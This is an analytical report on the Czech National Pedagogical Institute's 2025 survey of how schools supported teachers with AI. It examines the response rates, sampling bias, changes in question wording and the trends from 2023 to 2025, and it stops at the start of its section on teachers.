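# AI support for teachers in Czech schools: the National Pedagogical Institute's 2025 survey

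## The survey and the schools it covers

In August and September 2025 the National Pedagogical Institute (NPI ČR), the Czech state body that trains teachers and supports schools, surveyed school leaders and teachers across the country about digital education. The survey found that 91% of leaders reported that their school had given its teachers some support with artificial intelligence (AI), up from 62% a year earlier, and that 68% of teachers felt they needed training in using AI. These figures come from NPI ČR's *Digitální vzdělávání ve školách* ("Digital education in schools", 2026). Keményová (2026) repeated them in the daily Hospodářské noviny, in *AI ve výuce není podvádění, říkají odborníci. Školy však potřebují jasná pravidla*.

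In this survey, a school leader is a head or deputy head who answered on behalf of a school. Support is anything that person considered help with AI, from a workshop to a written guide. A school that held a single workshop therefore counts the same in the 91% figure as one that trained its whole staff for a year.

### The institute

The education ministry (MŠMT) chooses the NPI's director. In its advertisement for the post, MŠMT (2026) gives the institute's full name, which describes it as a facility for the further education of teaching staff. The NPI mainly provides training, but it also writes guidance on the national curriculum and sends consultants to help schools buy and secure their computers. It has worked on AI since the spring of 2023, when, according to Keményová, it formed an expert group that drew up separate recommendations for heads, teachers, pupils and parents. Over three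 years it trained almost 15,000 teachers in AI.

The NPI has an interest in the results, because it supplies some of the support it asked school leaders about and used the yearly surveys to evaluate one of its own projects. Some leaders may also have wanted to look diligent to an institute that offers their staff free courses. However, the NPI published results unfavourable to its training, including that the share of teachers with AI training had hardly changed since 2024.

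### Three kinds of school

The survey covered basic schools, gymnasiums and secondary vocational schools. A basic school (*základní škola*) teaches grades 1 to 9, to children aged about six to fifteen, and school is compulsory at this age. A gymnasium is an academic secondary school that prepares pupils for university and ends with the *maturita*, the Czech school-leaving examination. Some gymnasiums also run longer programmes for pupils who would otherwise be in the upper grades of basic school.

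Secondary vocational schools (*střední odborná škola*) teach a trade or profession. Their programmes lead to the *maturita*, an apprenticeship certificate, both or, in a few cases, neither. Most of the vocational respondents in 2025 worked at a school that offered a *maturita* course without an apprenticeship, perhaps alongside other programmes.

The type of school matters to every average in the survey, because teachers of seven-year-olds face different questions about AI than teachers of eighteen-year-olds. Of the 1,183 leaders who took part, 757 came from basic schools, 316 from vocational schools, 106 from gymnasiums and four from schools that are both basic school and gymnasium. Overall percentages for leaders therefore mostly reflect basic schools. NPI ČR makes the same point about its funding figures, where the large number of basic schools pulls the total away from what the other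 two types reported.

### What a school decides for itself

Czech schools have considerable freedom to design their own curriculum. The ministry sets out what pupils should learn in a national framework programme for each type of education (*rámcový vzdělávací program*, or RVP). Each school then writes its own school programme (*školní vzdělávací program*, or ŠVP) within that framework and teaches from it.

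According to school leaders, 74% of schools involved their computing teachers when they rewrote the digital parts of their programmes, and 71% involved their ICT coordinator, who looks after the school's digital technology. Only 37% involved teachers of other subjects. Nearly a third of schools changed the whole computing subject or planned to, while almost two thirds changed part of it and kept teaching other parts as before.

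Schools make their own rules on equipment as well. Among basic schools, 16% ban pupils' own devices from the building, while hardly any gymnasiums or vocational schools do. Fewer than three quarters of schools coordinate how much digital technology different subjects use, and among gymnasiums the share is 42%. School leaders can also set AI rules for the whole school or leave the matter to each teacher, and they largely decide what help to arrange for their staff. National rules therefore would not have shown what help teachers were getting, so the NPI had to ask schools individually.

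### A survey about something else

The NPI designed the survey to follow a revision of the national framework, not because of AI. The revision took effect for basic schools and gymnasiums on 1 September 2021 and, in a similar form, for vocational schools on 1 September 2023. NPI ČR's *Cesta škol k rozvoji digitální kompetence a informatického myšlení* (2025) describes two main changes. The revision replaced the old subject of information and communication technology with informatics, in which pupils handle data, work with algorithms and learn the basics of programming. It also added digital competence to the six existing key competences, the broad abilities that all subjects should develop. History and biology teachers, for example, now have to think about digital skills, which the computing teacher could previously handle alone.

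Basic schools had until the school year 2024/2025 to start teaching from the revised programme, and gymnasiums and vocational schools had until 2025/2026. Many secondary schools waited until the deadline, and 69% of the vocational schools in the survey made the change only in 2025. The questionnaires therefore reached many secondary schools in the weeks when they were starting to use the programme.

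(This revision is easy to confuse with the larger one that the ministry is preparing for basic schools. In MŠMT's *Vzdělávání v roce 2025 v datech* the education minister, Robert Plaga, explains a decision to put that reform back by a year, partly so that the ministry and the NPI could prepare a model school programme.)

The NPI ran a project called DIGI to help schools with the 2021 changes. The National Recovery Plan, the Czech programme for spending the European Union's post-pandemic recovery funds, paid for it. MŠMT's *Souhrn čerpání finančních prostředků v rámci Národního plánu obnovy (2020–2026)* (2025), a summary of that spending, lists DIGI's budget as 385 million Czech crowns and its term as 1 January 2022 to 31 March 2026. A smaller sister project, AIDIG, had 44 million crowns from January 2024 to January 2026 to prepare teachers for new digital technology, including generative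 AI. Both budgets were much smaller than the roughly 4.5 billion crowns that the ministry paid directly to schools between 2020 and 2024 for distance teaching during the pandemic, laptops and tablets to lend to disadvantaged pupils, and teaching aids such as robots and 3D printers.

DIGI offered courses, webinars, workshops for whole staffs and consultations, all free and voluntary. By 30 June 2025, eight weeks before the survey opened, 4,886 of the 5,411 schools that the NPI monitored had used at least one of these, and 43,106 teachers and leaders had attended. The targets had been 3,370 schools and 10,400 people. On average, a participating school sent eight people, who together spent 76 hours in training.

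Those 4,886 schools are 90% of the total, which is close to the 91% of schools with AI support only by coincidence. The 90% includes every school that sent at least one person to a DIGI event on any digital topic over three and a half years, and many of those events had nothing to do with AI. A webinar introducing teachers to generative AI was among the most popular courses, but only 32% of schools chose it.

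The 2025 survey was part of a yearly series of school surveys that the NPI began in 2022 to judge how DIGI was working. The NPI assumed that a reform succeeds only if the people it affects agree with it and have the means to carry it out, so it asked whether teachers had enough information, whether they took part in rewriting the school programme, what equipment they had and what training they wanted. The last of the report's five thematic chapters covers AI and takes up eleven of about sixty pages.

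The 2021 revision predates ChatGPT, and the new informatics covers AI mainly through machine learning. Of the informatics teachers in the survey, 64% gave at least medium emphasis to the basics of machine learning, compared with more than 90% for data security and responsible behaviour online. The institute added questions about chatbots to a survey that already had its purpose and respondents. Fortunately for the history of AI in Czech schools, this produced comparable figures from several years, with some changes of wording and coverage. However, the AI questions shared a half-hour questionnaire with many other topics, so they could not cover in much detail what a school's support consisted of or how good it was.

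### How the NPI collected the answers

The NPI sent the survey to all basic schools, gymnasiums and secondary vocational schools from 25 August 2025 and accepted answers until 30 September. The survey had four questionnaires: one for leaders and one for teachers at basic schools and gymnasiums, and one for each of these groups at vocational schools, which joined later. Participation was voluntary, and a questionnaire took about 30 minutes to fill in.

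In all 6,180 people answered, 1,183 of them leaders and 4,997 teachers. NPI ČR breaks them down as follows.

| | Schools approached | Leaders who answered | Teachers who answered | Schools these teachers came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic schools and gymnasiums | 4,646 | 867 | 3,499 | 641 |
| Secondary vocational schools | 994 | 316 | 1,498 | 197 |
| Total | 5,640 | 1,183 | 4,997 | 838 |

Only one leader per school could answer, so the 1,183 leaders came from 1,183 schools, about a fifth of those approached. The NPI sent the teachers' questionnaire to the schools, where the leader could choose whether to forward it to staff. Teachers whose leader did not forward it could not take part, whatever their views on AI. Where leaders did forward it, an average of six teachers per school replied. The teachers' sample is much larger than the leaders' but covers fewer schools.

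The leaders' answers cover 1,183 schools and the teachers' answers cover 838. The two sets cannot be matched school by school, because the published totals do not show how many schools appear in both. If leaders report plenty of support and teachers report a need for more, both may be right about the same schools, or they may be describing different ones.

Some questions also have fewer answers than the totals suggest. The question on the importance of various learning outcomes is labelled as going to all 1,183 leaders, but its results are based on 1,004 answers. Some respondents probably gave up partway through the questionnaire, which took half an hour and ran at the start of the school year.

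Volunteers tend to be people interested in the subject, and the NPI could test for this in one respect. It compared the basic schools and gymnasiums in its survey with ministry data on when schools nationwide began teaching from the revised programme. The surveyed schools had started earlier on average, and the NPI describes them as the more "active" ones, though it considers the difference small. This is somewhat reassuring about the sample as a whole, but the NPI had no comparable national data on AI, so the check does not show whether schools that were busy with AI were more willing to answer.

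The teachers who responded had spent an average of 19.2 years in the profession and the leaders 25.9. Both averages were somewhat lower at vocational schools.

### From the questionnaires to the newspaper

The NPI's report is dated 2026, without a month, and was online by late February of that year. The institute also offers interactive charts, one set for basic schools and gymnasiums and another for vocational schools.

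Keményová's article in Hospodářské noviny followed on 13 August 2026. It gives the survey's main figures and adds comments by the NPI's spokeswoman, Veronika Lucká Loosová, some of which go beyond the survey. Lucká Loosová said that teachers and pupils mostly use general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, and that tools made specially for teaching are not widely used. The NPI advises schools to use AI under a school licence, within the Microsoft or Google systems they already have, partly to protect personal data. Lucká Loosová also said that teachers often lack school rules and enough guidance from their leaders on how to work with AI. Yet the NPI had found support in 91% of schools. Both can be true only if much of that support is thin, or if it consists of a training session with little guidance afterwards.

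The newspaper report left out some of the survey's qualifications. In the survey, 68% of responding teachers felt a need for training, but the newspaper reported that 68% of teachers at basic and secondary schools want to learn to work with AI. It also presented the 91% figure as a share of schools in general. The NPI's own AI chapter had already used the phrase "all schools" where it can only mean those whose leaders answered.

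Keményová correctly dated the survey to the start of the school year 2025/2026, but a reader could still easily take the figures to describe the current state of schools. The first questionnaires had gone out almost twelve months before the article, and the last answers had come in ten and a half months before it. A whole school year passed between the survey and the article, so the 91% doesn't reflect any support that schools started or stopped giving their teachers after September 2025.

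## What school leaders reported

### Forms of support

The 91% of schools that supported their teachers with AI most often did so through training. According to NPI ČR, 82% of schools arranged training or workshops on AI, 43% offered written materials or guides, 29% drew on examples of good practice and 26% provided individual consultations. Only 1% of leaders said their school had given no support and was not planning any. The remaining 8% or so had presumably given none yet but intended to.

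Leaders could name several forms of support, so the four shares add up to 180%, and schools that gave any support gave about two forms on average. About 9% of schools supported their teachers through guides, examples or consultations but offered no training. The published totals are compatible with anything from almost no schools to 48% having held a workshop and done nothing else. The share would be 48% if the schools that offered examples or consultations were all among the 43% that had written guides, and close to zero if they were mostly different schools.

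The totals also don't measure how much support schools provided, and splitting them by form of support does not help much. The 26% with individual consultations would include both a school that pays a mentor to work with every teacher once a month for a year and a school where the computing teacher once helped a colleague log in to a chatbot, if its leader reported it.

Written guides vary just as much. For example, *Umělá inteligence jako asistent učitele* (2025), a question-and-answer sheet on the NPI's digital education website, digitalizace.rvp.cz, suggests using chatbots to draft lesson plans, quiz questions, worksheets, emails to parents and written assessments of pupils. A school that forwarded this sheet to its staff would count as having given support, whether a teacher found it very useful or never opened it.

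Leaders' preferences help explain why training is so far ahead. When the NPI asked which forms of further education they wanted on digital topics in general, leaders put webinars first and joint training for several teachers from one school second. Eighty-nine percent of leaders were willing to pay for joint training or one-day in-person courses. A single booking can cover a school's whole teaching staff, while individual consultations take up someone's time for each teacher. Yet when the NPI let teachers describe useful support in their own words, they most often asked for individual consultations.

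### The question and its base

In 2023 and 2024 the NPI asked leaders what support in the area of AI they had provided to their teaching staff, according to the institute's comparison of its earlier waves on digitalizace.rvp.cz. The question is phrased as if there had been some support, although leaders could answer that there had been none. It also sets no time limit, so a leader could count a workshop from two years before. If the 2025 question kept this form, some of the 91% may reflect old support that the school never followed up.

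The answer options changed between the two years. In 2024, leaders could choose training, training combined with discussions with students or parents, "other", or one of two versions of "none so far". The 2025 survey listed guides, examples of good practice and consultations as separate answers, which made it easier for leaders to find one that applied.

In the earlier waves, the NPI asked this question only of leaders who had already come across AI. In 2025 it applied the same condition to its question on school rules, and probably to the one on support too. The condition cannot have excluded many people, because almost every leader in the survey used AI. Even if one leader in twenty had never come across it, and none of their schools had given any support, the 91% would fall only to about 86%.

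Leaders who gave up before reaching the AI questions are probably a bigger gap. In 2024, 950 leaders from basic schools and gymnasiums began the questionnaire and 622 answered the question on support. Of the missing 328, about 60 had never come across AI and the other 268 or so had dropped out or skipped the AI questions, based on figures in the NPI's comparison of leaders and teachers from that year, also on digitalizace.rvp.cz. The questionnaire was long, with 63 questions in the version for vocational leaders, according to the separate report on them on the same site. Leaders also dropped out of the 2025 questionnaire, and only 1,004 answered one of its questions, so the 91% probably describes somewhat fewer than 1,183 schools. Leaders who finish a long questionnaire about digital education are also likely to be the ones who care about it.

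### School rules and AI strategies

Few schools had turned their support into a common policy. Among schools whose leaders had come across AI, 61% let individual teachers set the rules for using it. Just under a third had school-wide rules on when people may use generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or other content. These rules were more common at gymnasiums and vocational schools. Another 8% had not addressed AI, though most of them planned to do so soon. Only two schools had banned it.

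The 61% may include schools that have never discussed AI. In the 2024 wave, the corresponding answer was that the school allows AI and lets each teacher decide how to use it. Teachers decide for themselves when a school has never discussed AI, so its leader could have picked this answer too. NPI ČR interprets the answer as a conscious decision to hand over much of the responsibility, which may be right for many schools.

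School-wide rules on AI may not have spread much in two years. Kopecký (2023), in *Česká škola a umělá inteligence 2023*, surveyed 2,175 teachers and found that 70% of the schools where they worked had nothing on AI in their internal rules. In the NPI's 2025 survey, more than two thirds of schools still had no school-wide rules. The comparison is loose because teachers answered the first survey, school leaders answered the second, and the questions differed.

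Even fewer schools, about a tenth, had an AI strategy, meaning a worked-out plan for using AI. The share was 17% among gymnasiums, 14% among vocational schools and 7% among basic schools. If every leader in the survey answered this question, that comes to about 18 gymnasiums, 44 vocational schools and 53 basic schools.

Lucká Loosová, the NPI's spokeswoman, told Keményová that the difference between school types reflects the pupils' age, because teachers consider the fifth or sixth grade the right time to begin systematic work with AI. A basic school where half the pupils are under eleven does have less reason to plan lessons that use chatbots. Rules for AI were likewise a frequent topic of discussion with parents at gymnasiums and vocational schools, and the least frequent one at basic schools. But the pupils' age explains less about teachers' own use of AI. A teacher of seven-year-olds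 can also use it to prepare worksheets or write to parents, and a school needs some agreement on this however young its pupils are.

Combined with the 91%, these figures mean that about eight in ten schools had supported their teachers without a strategy. Well over half had done so without school-wide rules, which fits Lucká Loosová's complaint that teachers often lack them.

### Free tools and personal data

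School leaders reported that 86% of schools relied on free access to AI tools, and 9% had bought licences for their teachers. Buying licences is the clearest sign in the AI chapter that a school has committed money, although it does not guarantee that teachers use the tools or know how to.

School leaders who reported "free access" could have meant different things. Some teachers may paste whatever is at hand into a public chatbot through a private account, while others may use an AI assistant that comes at no extra charge with the school's Microsoft or Google account. These uses carry different risks to personal data, so the 86% is an upper limit on the share of schools that depend on unprotected tools, and the true share may be much lower.

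Lucká Loosová told Keményová that the NPI sees a risk in schools introducing various tools without examining how they affect security and the protection of personal data. Some everyday uses of AI in schools raise this problem. For example, a teacher can draft a written assessment of a pupil more easily by giving the chatbot the pupil's name, marks and difficulties. School leaders face the same temptation to enter personal data, because at work they use AI mostly for administration, organising their work, and preparing and revising documents.

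In May 2026, eight months after the survey, the education ministry gave school leaders more specific advice in a leaflet, *Zásady bezpečného využívání AI pro vedení škol* (2026). It tells them never to enter internal information, passwords to school systems, or the names, birth numbers or addresses of pupils and staff into AI tools. It advises them to use school accounts with data protection instead of unsecured public versions, define what the school wants AI for, and agree with staff on what they may enter into it. They should also check any law that a chatbot cites against official sources. The leaflet's general principle is that a school should manage the introduction of AI and not let it happen spontaneously.

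This seems at odds with the 61% of schools that leave the rules to each teacher, but there is a good case for letting teachers decide. They know their pupils and their subject, and a rule that suits an essay in Czech may be useless in a programming class or in second grade. Half of the school leaders who use AI have done so only occasionally, and they are not obviously better placed to judge. Teachers also told the NPI that they want to be free to choose whether and how to use AI in their lessons. A detailed school rule may also go out of date within months as the tools change.

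These arguments apply to teaching but not to personal data. An individual teacher can hardly check how a company stores what users type in, and it makes no sense for teachers at one school to reach different conclusions about the same chatbot. Pupils and parents would also have trouble knowing what to expect. A school could sensibly decide which tools are allowed and how personal data is handled, and let teachers decide how to use AI in lessons. The teachers who asked for freedom also asked their schools to clarify the rules, which suggests that many would accept this division.

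Lucká Loosová recommended a similar middle course, in which leaders involve teachers in discussing the rules. Eva Nečasová, co-founder of AI dětem ("AI for children"), a non-profit organisation that helps schools introduce AI, told Keményová in the summer of 2026 that basic and secondary schools were now mainly dealing with what to allow, what to forbid and how to work with the tools safely. Some of the schools without rules in the 2025 survey may therefore have adopted them since.

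### The schools that did not answer

Leaders from 21% of the schools the NPI approached took part. The rate was 19% for basic schools and gymnasiums combined and 32% for vocational schools. If the 1,183 participating schools were a random sample, the 91% figure would be accurate to within two percentage points. But the schools volunteered, so the 4,457 schools where no leader responded are a more serious source of uncertainty.

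About 1,077 of the 1,183 responding schools (91%) reported giving support, which is 19% of all 5,640 schools. The schools that did not respond make up the other 79% of the total, so the national percentage is 19 plus 0.79 times the percentage of those schools that gave support.

| Silent schools that gave support | All schools that gave support |
|---|---|
| 0% | 19% |
| 39% | 50% |
| 54% | 62% |
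| 71% | 75% |
| 81% | 83% |
| 91% | 91% |
| 100% | 98% |

Based on the answers alone, the national share could therefore be anywhere between 19% and 98%. The extremes are not realistic, since it is hard to imagine that no school outside the survey held a workshop on AI. The middle rows are more useful. If the schools that did not respond were ten points behind those that did, the national share would be 83%, and if they were twenty points behind, it would be 75%. For the national share to be as low as 62%, the previous year's survey result, the share among schools that did not respond would have to be about 54%, or 37 points lower than among those that did. The 62% also came from volunteers, so it was not a national figure either. If only 1,004 leaders answered the question, the results change only slightly, with the lower limit dropping to 16% and the 54% rising to 56%.

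The mix of school types has little effect on the 91% figure. Vocational schools were more likely to respond, and supplied 27% of the leaders although they made up only 18% of the schools approached. Even if every vocational school in the survey had supported its teachers, weighting each school type by its share of the schools approached would lower the figure only to about 90%.

Responses from schools that took part every year give a stronger reason for caution. In 2024, 41% of all responding leaders at basic schools and gymnasiums reported that their school had not yet given any support with AI, compared with 35% among schools that had answered every wave since 2022, according to the NPI's comparison of waves on digitalizace.rvp.cz. One would expect this difference if interest in digital education makes schools both answer surveys and support their teachers. It suggests a national share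 below 91%, although the group that answered every wave included only 110 leaders, so the six-point difference may be due to chance.

The NPI also compared its respondents with ministry data on when schools began to teach from the revised curriculum, and found a small difference in the same direction. Among basic schools, 1% of respondents had waited until the last possible year, compared with 2% nationwide. A gap of 37 points in AI support would be surprising between groups of schools that differ so little in this respect. However, the revision was compulsory and had a deadline, while AI support was optional and had none, so a school could easily adopt the curriculum on time and still give its teachers no support with AI.

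A single question on AI in a staffing survey that reached almost all Czech schools would have removed most of the uncertainty about the schools that did not respond to the Institute's survey. *Stav zajištění výuky učiteli* (2025) presents the results of that staffing survey, which ran from 22 April to 12 May 2025 and asked about the number, age and qualifications of teachers and how many more the schools would need.

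### How reliable the leaders' answers are

Even among the schools that answered, the 91% depends on what one person at each school reported. Leaders who wanted to look diligent to the NPI had a reason to exaggerate, and they could not count on complete anonymity. In 2024 the institute matched leaders' and teachers' answers by school, so it must have known which school each answer came from.

Leaders tend to describe their schools more favourably than teachers do. At basic schools and gymnasiums in 2024, 92% of leaders agreed that help was available when technology failed, compared with 75% of teachers. 86% of leaders thought that most teachers had taken part in decisions about the revised school programme, while 71% of teachers said they had been involved. The differences persisted when the NPI compared only leaders and teachers from the same schools. In 2025, nearly three quarters of leaders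 said their school continuously evaluated changes in digital teaching, but 39% of teachers did not evaluate such changes in their own lessons at all.

Leaders and teachers gave similar answers about AI training, however. The 2024 comparison on digitalizace.rvp.cz found that 60% of leaders at basic schools and gymnasiums had organised some, and that 62% of teachers at the same schools had attended some. If leaders had reported workshops that never happened, teachers would probably have reported clearly less training than leaders did. The test is imperfect, because teachers can also take courses elsewhere, which could hide such a difference. The comparison also included only 72 leaders, alongside 309 teachers.

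In vocational schools, 72% of leaders reported that their school had organised training or support, while 63% of teachers had attended training. The gap remained when the NPI compared leaders and teachers from the same schools, but it considers this result only indicative because the matched group included so few leaders. The gap could also have arisen if all the workshops took place and some teachers did not attend. A smaller share of vocational leaders than teachers (76% compared with 82%) considered their school ready to develop pupils' digital skills.

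A head and a teacher can honestly disagree about whether help is sufficient or whether staff had a say in a decision, because these are matters of opinion. A workshop, however, has a date and usually an invoice, and the head is likely to have approved it, so the 82% for training is probably the most dependable part of the 91%. The 29% for examples of good practice is much less dependable, since almost any exchange between colleagues could qualify.

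The leaders also admitted shortcomings. Only a tenth said they had an AI strategy, although many more could have claimed one, as easily as a workshop, if they had mainly wanted to impress the NPI. A third did not think their teachers' digital skills were good enough for the revised curriculum, and 93% said their staff needed further training in digital trends.

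## How support grew between 2023 and 2025

The NPI's figures on AI support begin in the autumn of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out. About 27% of basic schools and gymnasiums had given their teachers some help with AI by then, and 59% had a year later. Vocational schools joined the survey in 2024, when 72% of them had provided such help. Across all three types of school, the NPI reports 62% for 2024 and 91% for 2025.

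| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Any support** | | | |
| Basic schools and gymnasiums | 27% | 59% | – |
| Vocational schools | – | 72% | – |
| All types | – | 62% | 91% |
| **Training** | | | |
| Basic schools and gymnasiums | 19% | 52% | – |
| Vocational schools | – | 67% | – |
| All types | – | 56% | 82% |
| **No support and no plans for any** | | | |
| Basic schools and gymnasiums | 43% | 16% | – |
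| Vocational schools | – | 8% | – |
| All types | – | 14% | 1% |

The 2023 column comes from NPI ČR's *Jak jsou na tom školy se zaváděním ICT revizí* ("How schools are getting on with the ICT revisions"), which covers 634 leaders' answers on AI support. Of these leaders, 15% had organised training for teachers, 4% had organised training and also discussed AI with students or parents, and 8% answered "other". Another 30% had done nothing yet but planned to by the end of the calendar year, and 43% had no plans. (The text of the report puts this last group at more than half, but only the 43% in its chart makes the answers add up to 100%.)

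In 2023, 56% of gymnasiums had given teachers some support, compared with about a quarter of basic schools, although only 69 gymnasium leaders answered. Six percent of gymnasiums had neither given support nor planned any, compared with 47% of basic schools. By the autumn of 2024, support across both types of school combined had roughly reached the level of gymnasiums a year earlier.

The 62% for 2024 is the average of 59% and 72%, weighted by the number of leaders who answered in each group (622 and 206). It counts everyone who answered "other" as having given support. *Připravenost škol na rozvoj digitálních kompetencí* ("Schools' readiness to develop digital competences"), the NPI's report on vocational leaders in 2024, leaves those answers out and puts support at 67%. The NPI has therefore published two figures for the same schools in the same year.

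The growth was close to what leaders had planned. In 2023, 27% had given support and another 30% intended to, for a total of 57%. A year later, 59% had given support. In 2024, the same two groups made up about 86% of leaders, and in 2025, 91% had given support. Different schools answered each year, so the comparison is rough, but the match makes it unlikely that the increase came mainly from changes in the questionnaire.

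Because the earlier questions set no time limit, the figures are closer to a count of schools that had ever started giving support than a measure of how much they gave. On this reading, schools started at a fairly steady pace, with the share rising by 32 percentage points in the first year (among basic schools and gymnasiums) and by 29 in the second (among all types). But fewer schools were left to start in the second year. If the samples are comparable, about 44% of the schools without support began giving it between 2023 and 2024, and about three quarters of the rest did by 2025.

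### How the question changed

In 2025 the NPI lengthened the list of answers and let leaders tick more than one. In 2023 and 2024 they could pick only one, and a leader whose school had passed round a written guide had to choose between "other" and "none so far".

Of the vocational leaders who chose "other" in 2024, five wrote that teachers could look for training themselves, three that colleagues shared good practice, for example in informal discussions, and two that teachers could attend outside seminars. All ten count towards the 72%, although letting teachers find their own training is hardly support.

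In 2024, only three of 206 leaders mentioned good practice, which they had to think of themselves. In 2025 it was on the list of answers, and 29% ticked it. Much of the difference arises because leaders who chose training in 2024 could not add another answer. But seeing an answer on a list also reminds people of things they would not otherwise have counted.

The percentages also cover different groups of leaders. The NPI seems to have put the 2023 question on support to all leaders, since 634 answered it and 635 answered a general question on digital technology that went to everybody. In 2024 it put the question only to leaders who had already come across AI, which excluded about 60 leaders from basic schools and gymnasiums and nine from vocational schools.

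Leaving some school leaders out of the 2024 figure makes the first year's growth look somewhat larger than it was. If none of their schools had given support, the 2024 figure for basic schools and gymnasiums would fall from 59% to about 54%. Support would still have doubled in a year, but it would have grown by 27 points instead of 32.

Between 2024 and 2025, the effect could only have understated the growth. If the condition still applied in 2025, as it probably did, 62% and 91% have the same base, and support grew by 29 percentage points. If the NPI had dropped it, the right starting point is the share of all leaders in 2024, about 57%, and support grew by 34 points.

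In 2024 several leaders from the same school could answer, while in 2023 and 2025 only one could. The 287 vocational leaders who took part in 2024 came from 235 schools, and one school submitted 13 questionnaires, eight of them complete. If those eight answers count as one, the share of vocational schools with support is between 71% and 74%, depending on what that school's leaders answered. The figure for all school types combined changes by less than a percentage point. Basic schools and gymnasiums averaged 1.18 responding leaders per school, so repeated answers can't have mattered much there either.

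### Training alone

Training is the only form of support that leaders could report in all three years, so it allows the closest comparison. Among basic schools and gymnasiums, 19% had organised training by 2023 and 52% by 2024. With vocational schools included, the figure was about 56% in 2024 and 82% in 2025. Training therefore accounts for most of the growth in support between 2024 and 2025, and the new answers on guides and consultations account for little of it.

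A stricter test compares the 82% for training in 2025 with the 62% for everything that leaders counted as support in 2024. This assumes that every school giving only guides, examples or consultations in 2025 would have answered "none so far" to the old question. It also allows for 2024 leaders who had held a workshop but chose "other" because something else seemed more important. The share still rose by 20 points. The change of question therefore can't account for the whole rise, but it makes the size uncertain, since the published answers are compatible with anything from 20 to 34 points.

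In 2024, a reported 60% of leaders at basic schools and gymnasiums had organised training, close to the 62% of teachers from the same schools who had attended some. But the leaders' figure also includes those who answered "other". If that answer was as common at these schools as elsewhere, only about 52% of leaders had organised training. This gap does not suggest that leaders exaggerated, since they reported less training than their teachers did.

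The growth from 2024 to 2025 is harder to reconcile with teachers' reports, because the share who said they had taken AI training barely changed.

### Did other schools answer?

Vocational schools were ahead of other schools in AI support in 2024, so a larger share of them in the 2025 survey would have raised the average even if no school had changed, but only very slightly. Vocational leaders gave 24.9% of the answers on AI support in 2024 and made up 26.7% of all leaders in 2025. Multiplying this 1.8-point difference by vocational schools' 13-point lead gives an effect of 0.2 of a percentage point. Comparing everyone who began the questionnaire in 2024 with everyone who took part in 2025 gives about half a point.

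Most of the increase in support must also have come from basic schools and gymnasiums. Even if every vocational school in the 2025 survey had given support, the total could have reached 91% only if about 88% of basic schools and gymnasiums had too, which is 29 points more than in 2024.

A more serious possibility is that the survey attracted keener schools each year. The NPI can test this up to 2024, because some basic schools and gymnasiums had answered every wave since 2022. These schools gave 117 answers on AI support in 2023 and 110 in 2024, and the share with support rose from about 34% to about 65%. For training alone, the share rose from 22% to 55%, the same 33-point rise as among all respondents. In groups this small, chance could shift the 31-point rise in support by about 12 points either way, but it could not produce all of it.

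The AI chapter of the 2025 report does not track the same schools any further, so the rise to 91% needs a different test. If 62% of the 5,640 schools the NPI approached in 2025 had given support, the same share as in 2024, about 3,500 schools would have given support and 2,140 would not. About 1,077 of the leaders who answered in 2025 were from schools with support, and 106 were from schools without. If support had not grown, schools with support would therefore have had to be six times as likely to answer as the others (31% against 5%), although the two groups would have been equally likely to answer in 2024.

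If the survey had lost schools that were not interested in AI, the response rate would probably have fallen, but it rose. Leaders from about 17% of basic schools and gymnasiums took part in 2023 and from 19% in 2025. Among vocational schools, the share rose from 28% in 2024 to 32% in 2025, even though the NPI approached 994 of them instead of 837.

The respondents were not a representative sample of schools in any year, though. According to NPI ČR, 85% of the leaders who responded in 2023 came from schools that already received support from its digital education project. This affects estimates of the national share more than estimates of growth, as long as the schools that responded were similarly keen each year.

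Neither test can rule out that leaders became more generous in their answers. In 2023 most heads had arranged nothing on AI, so they had no reason to be embarrassed about saying so. By 2025 parents, the ministry and the NPI were talking about AI in schools, and heads might have searched harder for something to report. This would affect answers about loosely defined forms of support, such as good practice, more than answers about training, and training accounts for most of the rise.

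### Chatbots and school rules

Other answers from the same leaders also point to a real change. In 2023, 29% of basic schools and gymnasiums used free access to chatbots, and 69% had not dealt with access. In 2024, 62% of them used free access, as did 67% of vocational schools, or about 63% of all types together. In 2025, 86% of all types did. The NPI offered leaders the same answers in 2023 and 2024, so a change in the list can't have caused the first increase. Paid licences for teachers spread more slowly, from 1% of basic schools and gymnasiums in 2023 to 4% in 2024, and reached 9% of all types in 2025.

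School leaders were also using AI more themselves. Between 2024 and 2025 the share who used it rose by 32 percentage points, to nearly all of them. In the 2024 report on vocational schools, *Připravenost škol na rozvoj digitálních kompetencí*, 75% of leaders who used AI had free chatbot access at their school, compared with 45% of those who did not use it. Nine in ten leaders who used AI let pupils work with it, compared with 64% of those who did not. Leaders who have tried a chatbot probably find it easier to see why teachers might need a workshop. Leaders at schools already using AI may also have had more reason to try it, and the survey can't separate these two explanations.

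Across all school types, the share of schools that left it to each teacher to decide how to use AI rose by about 12 percentage points, from about half in 2024 to 61% in 2025. Comparing the 2025 figure with the 45% for basic schools and gymnasiums in 2024 gives a misleading increase of 16 points, because the 2025 figure also includes vocational schools, 63% of which already left the decision to teachers in 2024.

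There is no comparable figure for 2023 because the NPI added this answer only in 2024. The share of basic schools and gymnasiums that had not dealt with the use of AI fell from 77% in 2023 to 30% in 2024. The NPI attributes part of this fall to the new answer. A school that had never discussed AI could switch to it without having done anything in between.

Support more than tripled between 2023 and 2025, but school-wide conditions for using AI, an answer leaders could choose in all three years, spread much less. Among basic schools and gymnasiums, 23% had them in 2023 and 25% in 2024. The share among vocational schools was 22% in 2024. In 2025, the share for all school types was just under a third, about eight points above the 2023 figure.

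### Whether the survey continued in 2026

It is unclear whether the NPI ran the survey again in autumn 2026. In August 2026, Keményová described it as yearly and most recently held at the start of the previous school year, which suggests that it might continue. However, in its 2025 report, the NPI calls that year's survey the *poslední* of the series, which in Czech can mean either "latest" or "last".

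The funding suggests the last of these. NPI ČR used the yearly surveys to evaluate the DIGI project, which ended in March 2026. According to its case studies of eight basic schools, schools could draw on the project's support from 2022 to 2025. In a presentation that included response counts from the 2024 wave, the institute was already reminding schools that only a year was left. Unless it found other money or made the survey part of its regular work, it had no project left to evaluate in the autumn of 2026.

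The results of a 2026 wave, if there was one, may not appear for some time. The NPI analysed the 2023 and 2024 answers by the end of October each year, but the report on 2025 did not come out until 2026. A new wave could also show little further growth in support, since at most 9% of the surveyed schools had yet to start.

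## What teachers reported

Teachers know better than school leaders whether they attended an AI workshop and what they have done with AI since. According to their 2025 answers, AI use is spreading much faster than AI training. Several of the published percentages are easy to misread because the NPI calculated them as shares of AI users or other smaller groups, not of all teachers.

### The teachers who answered

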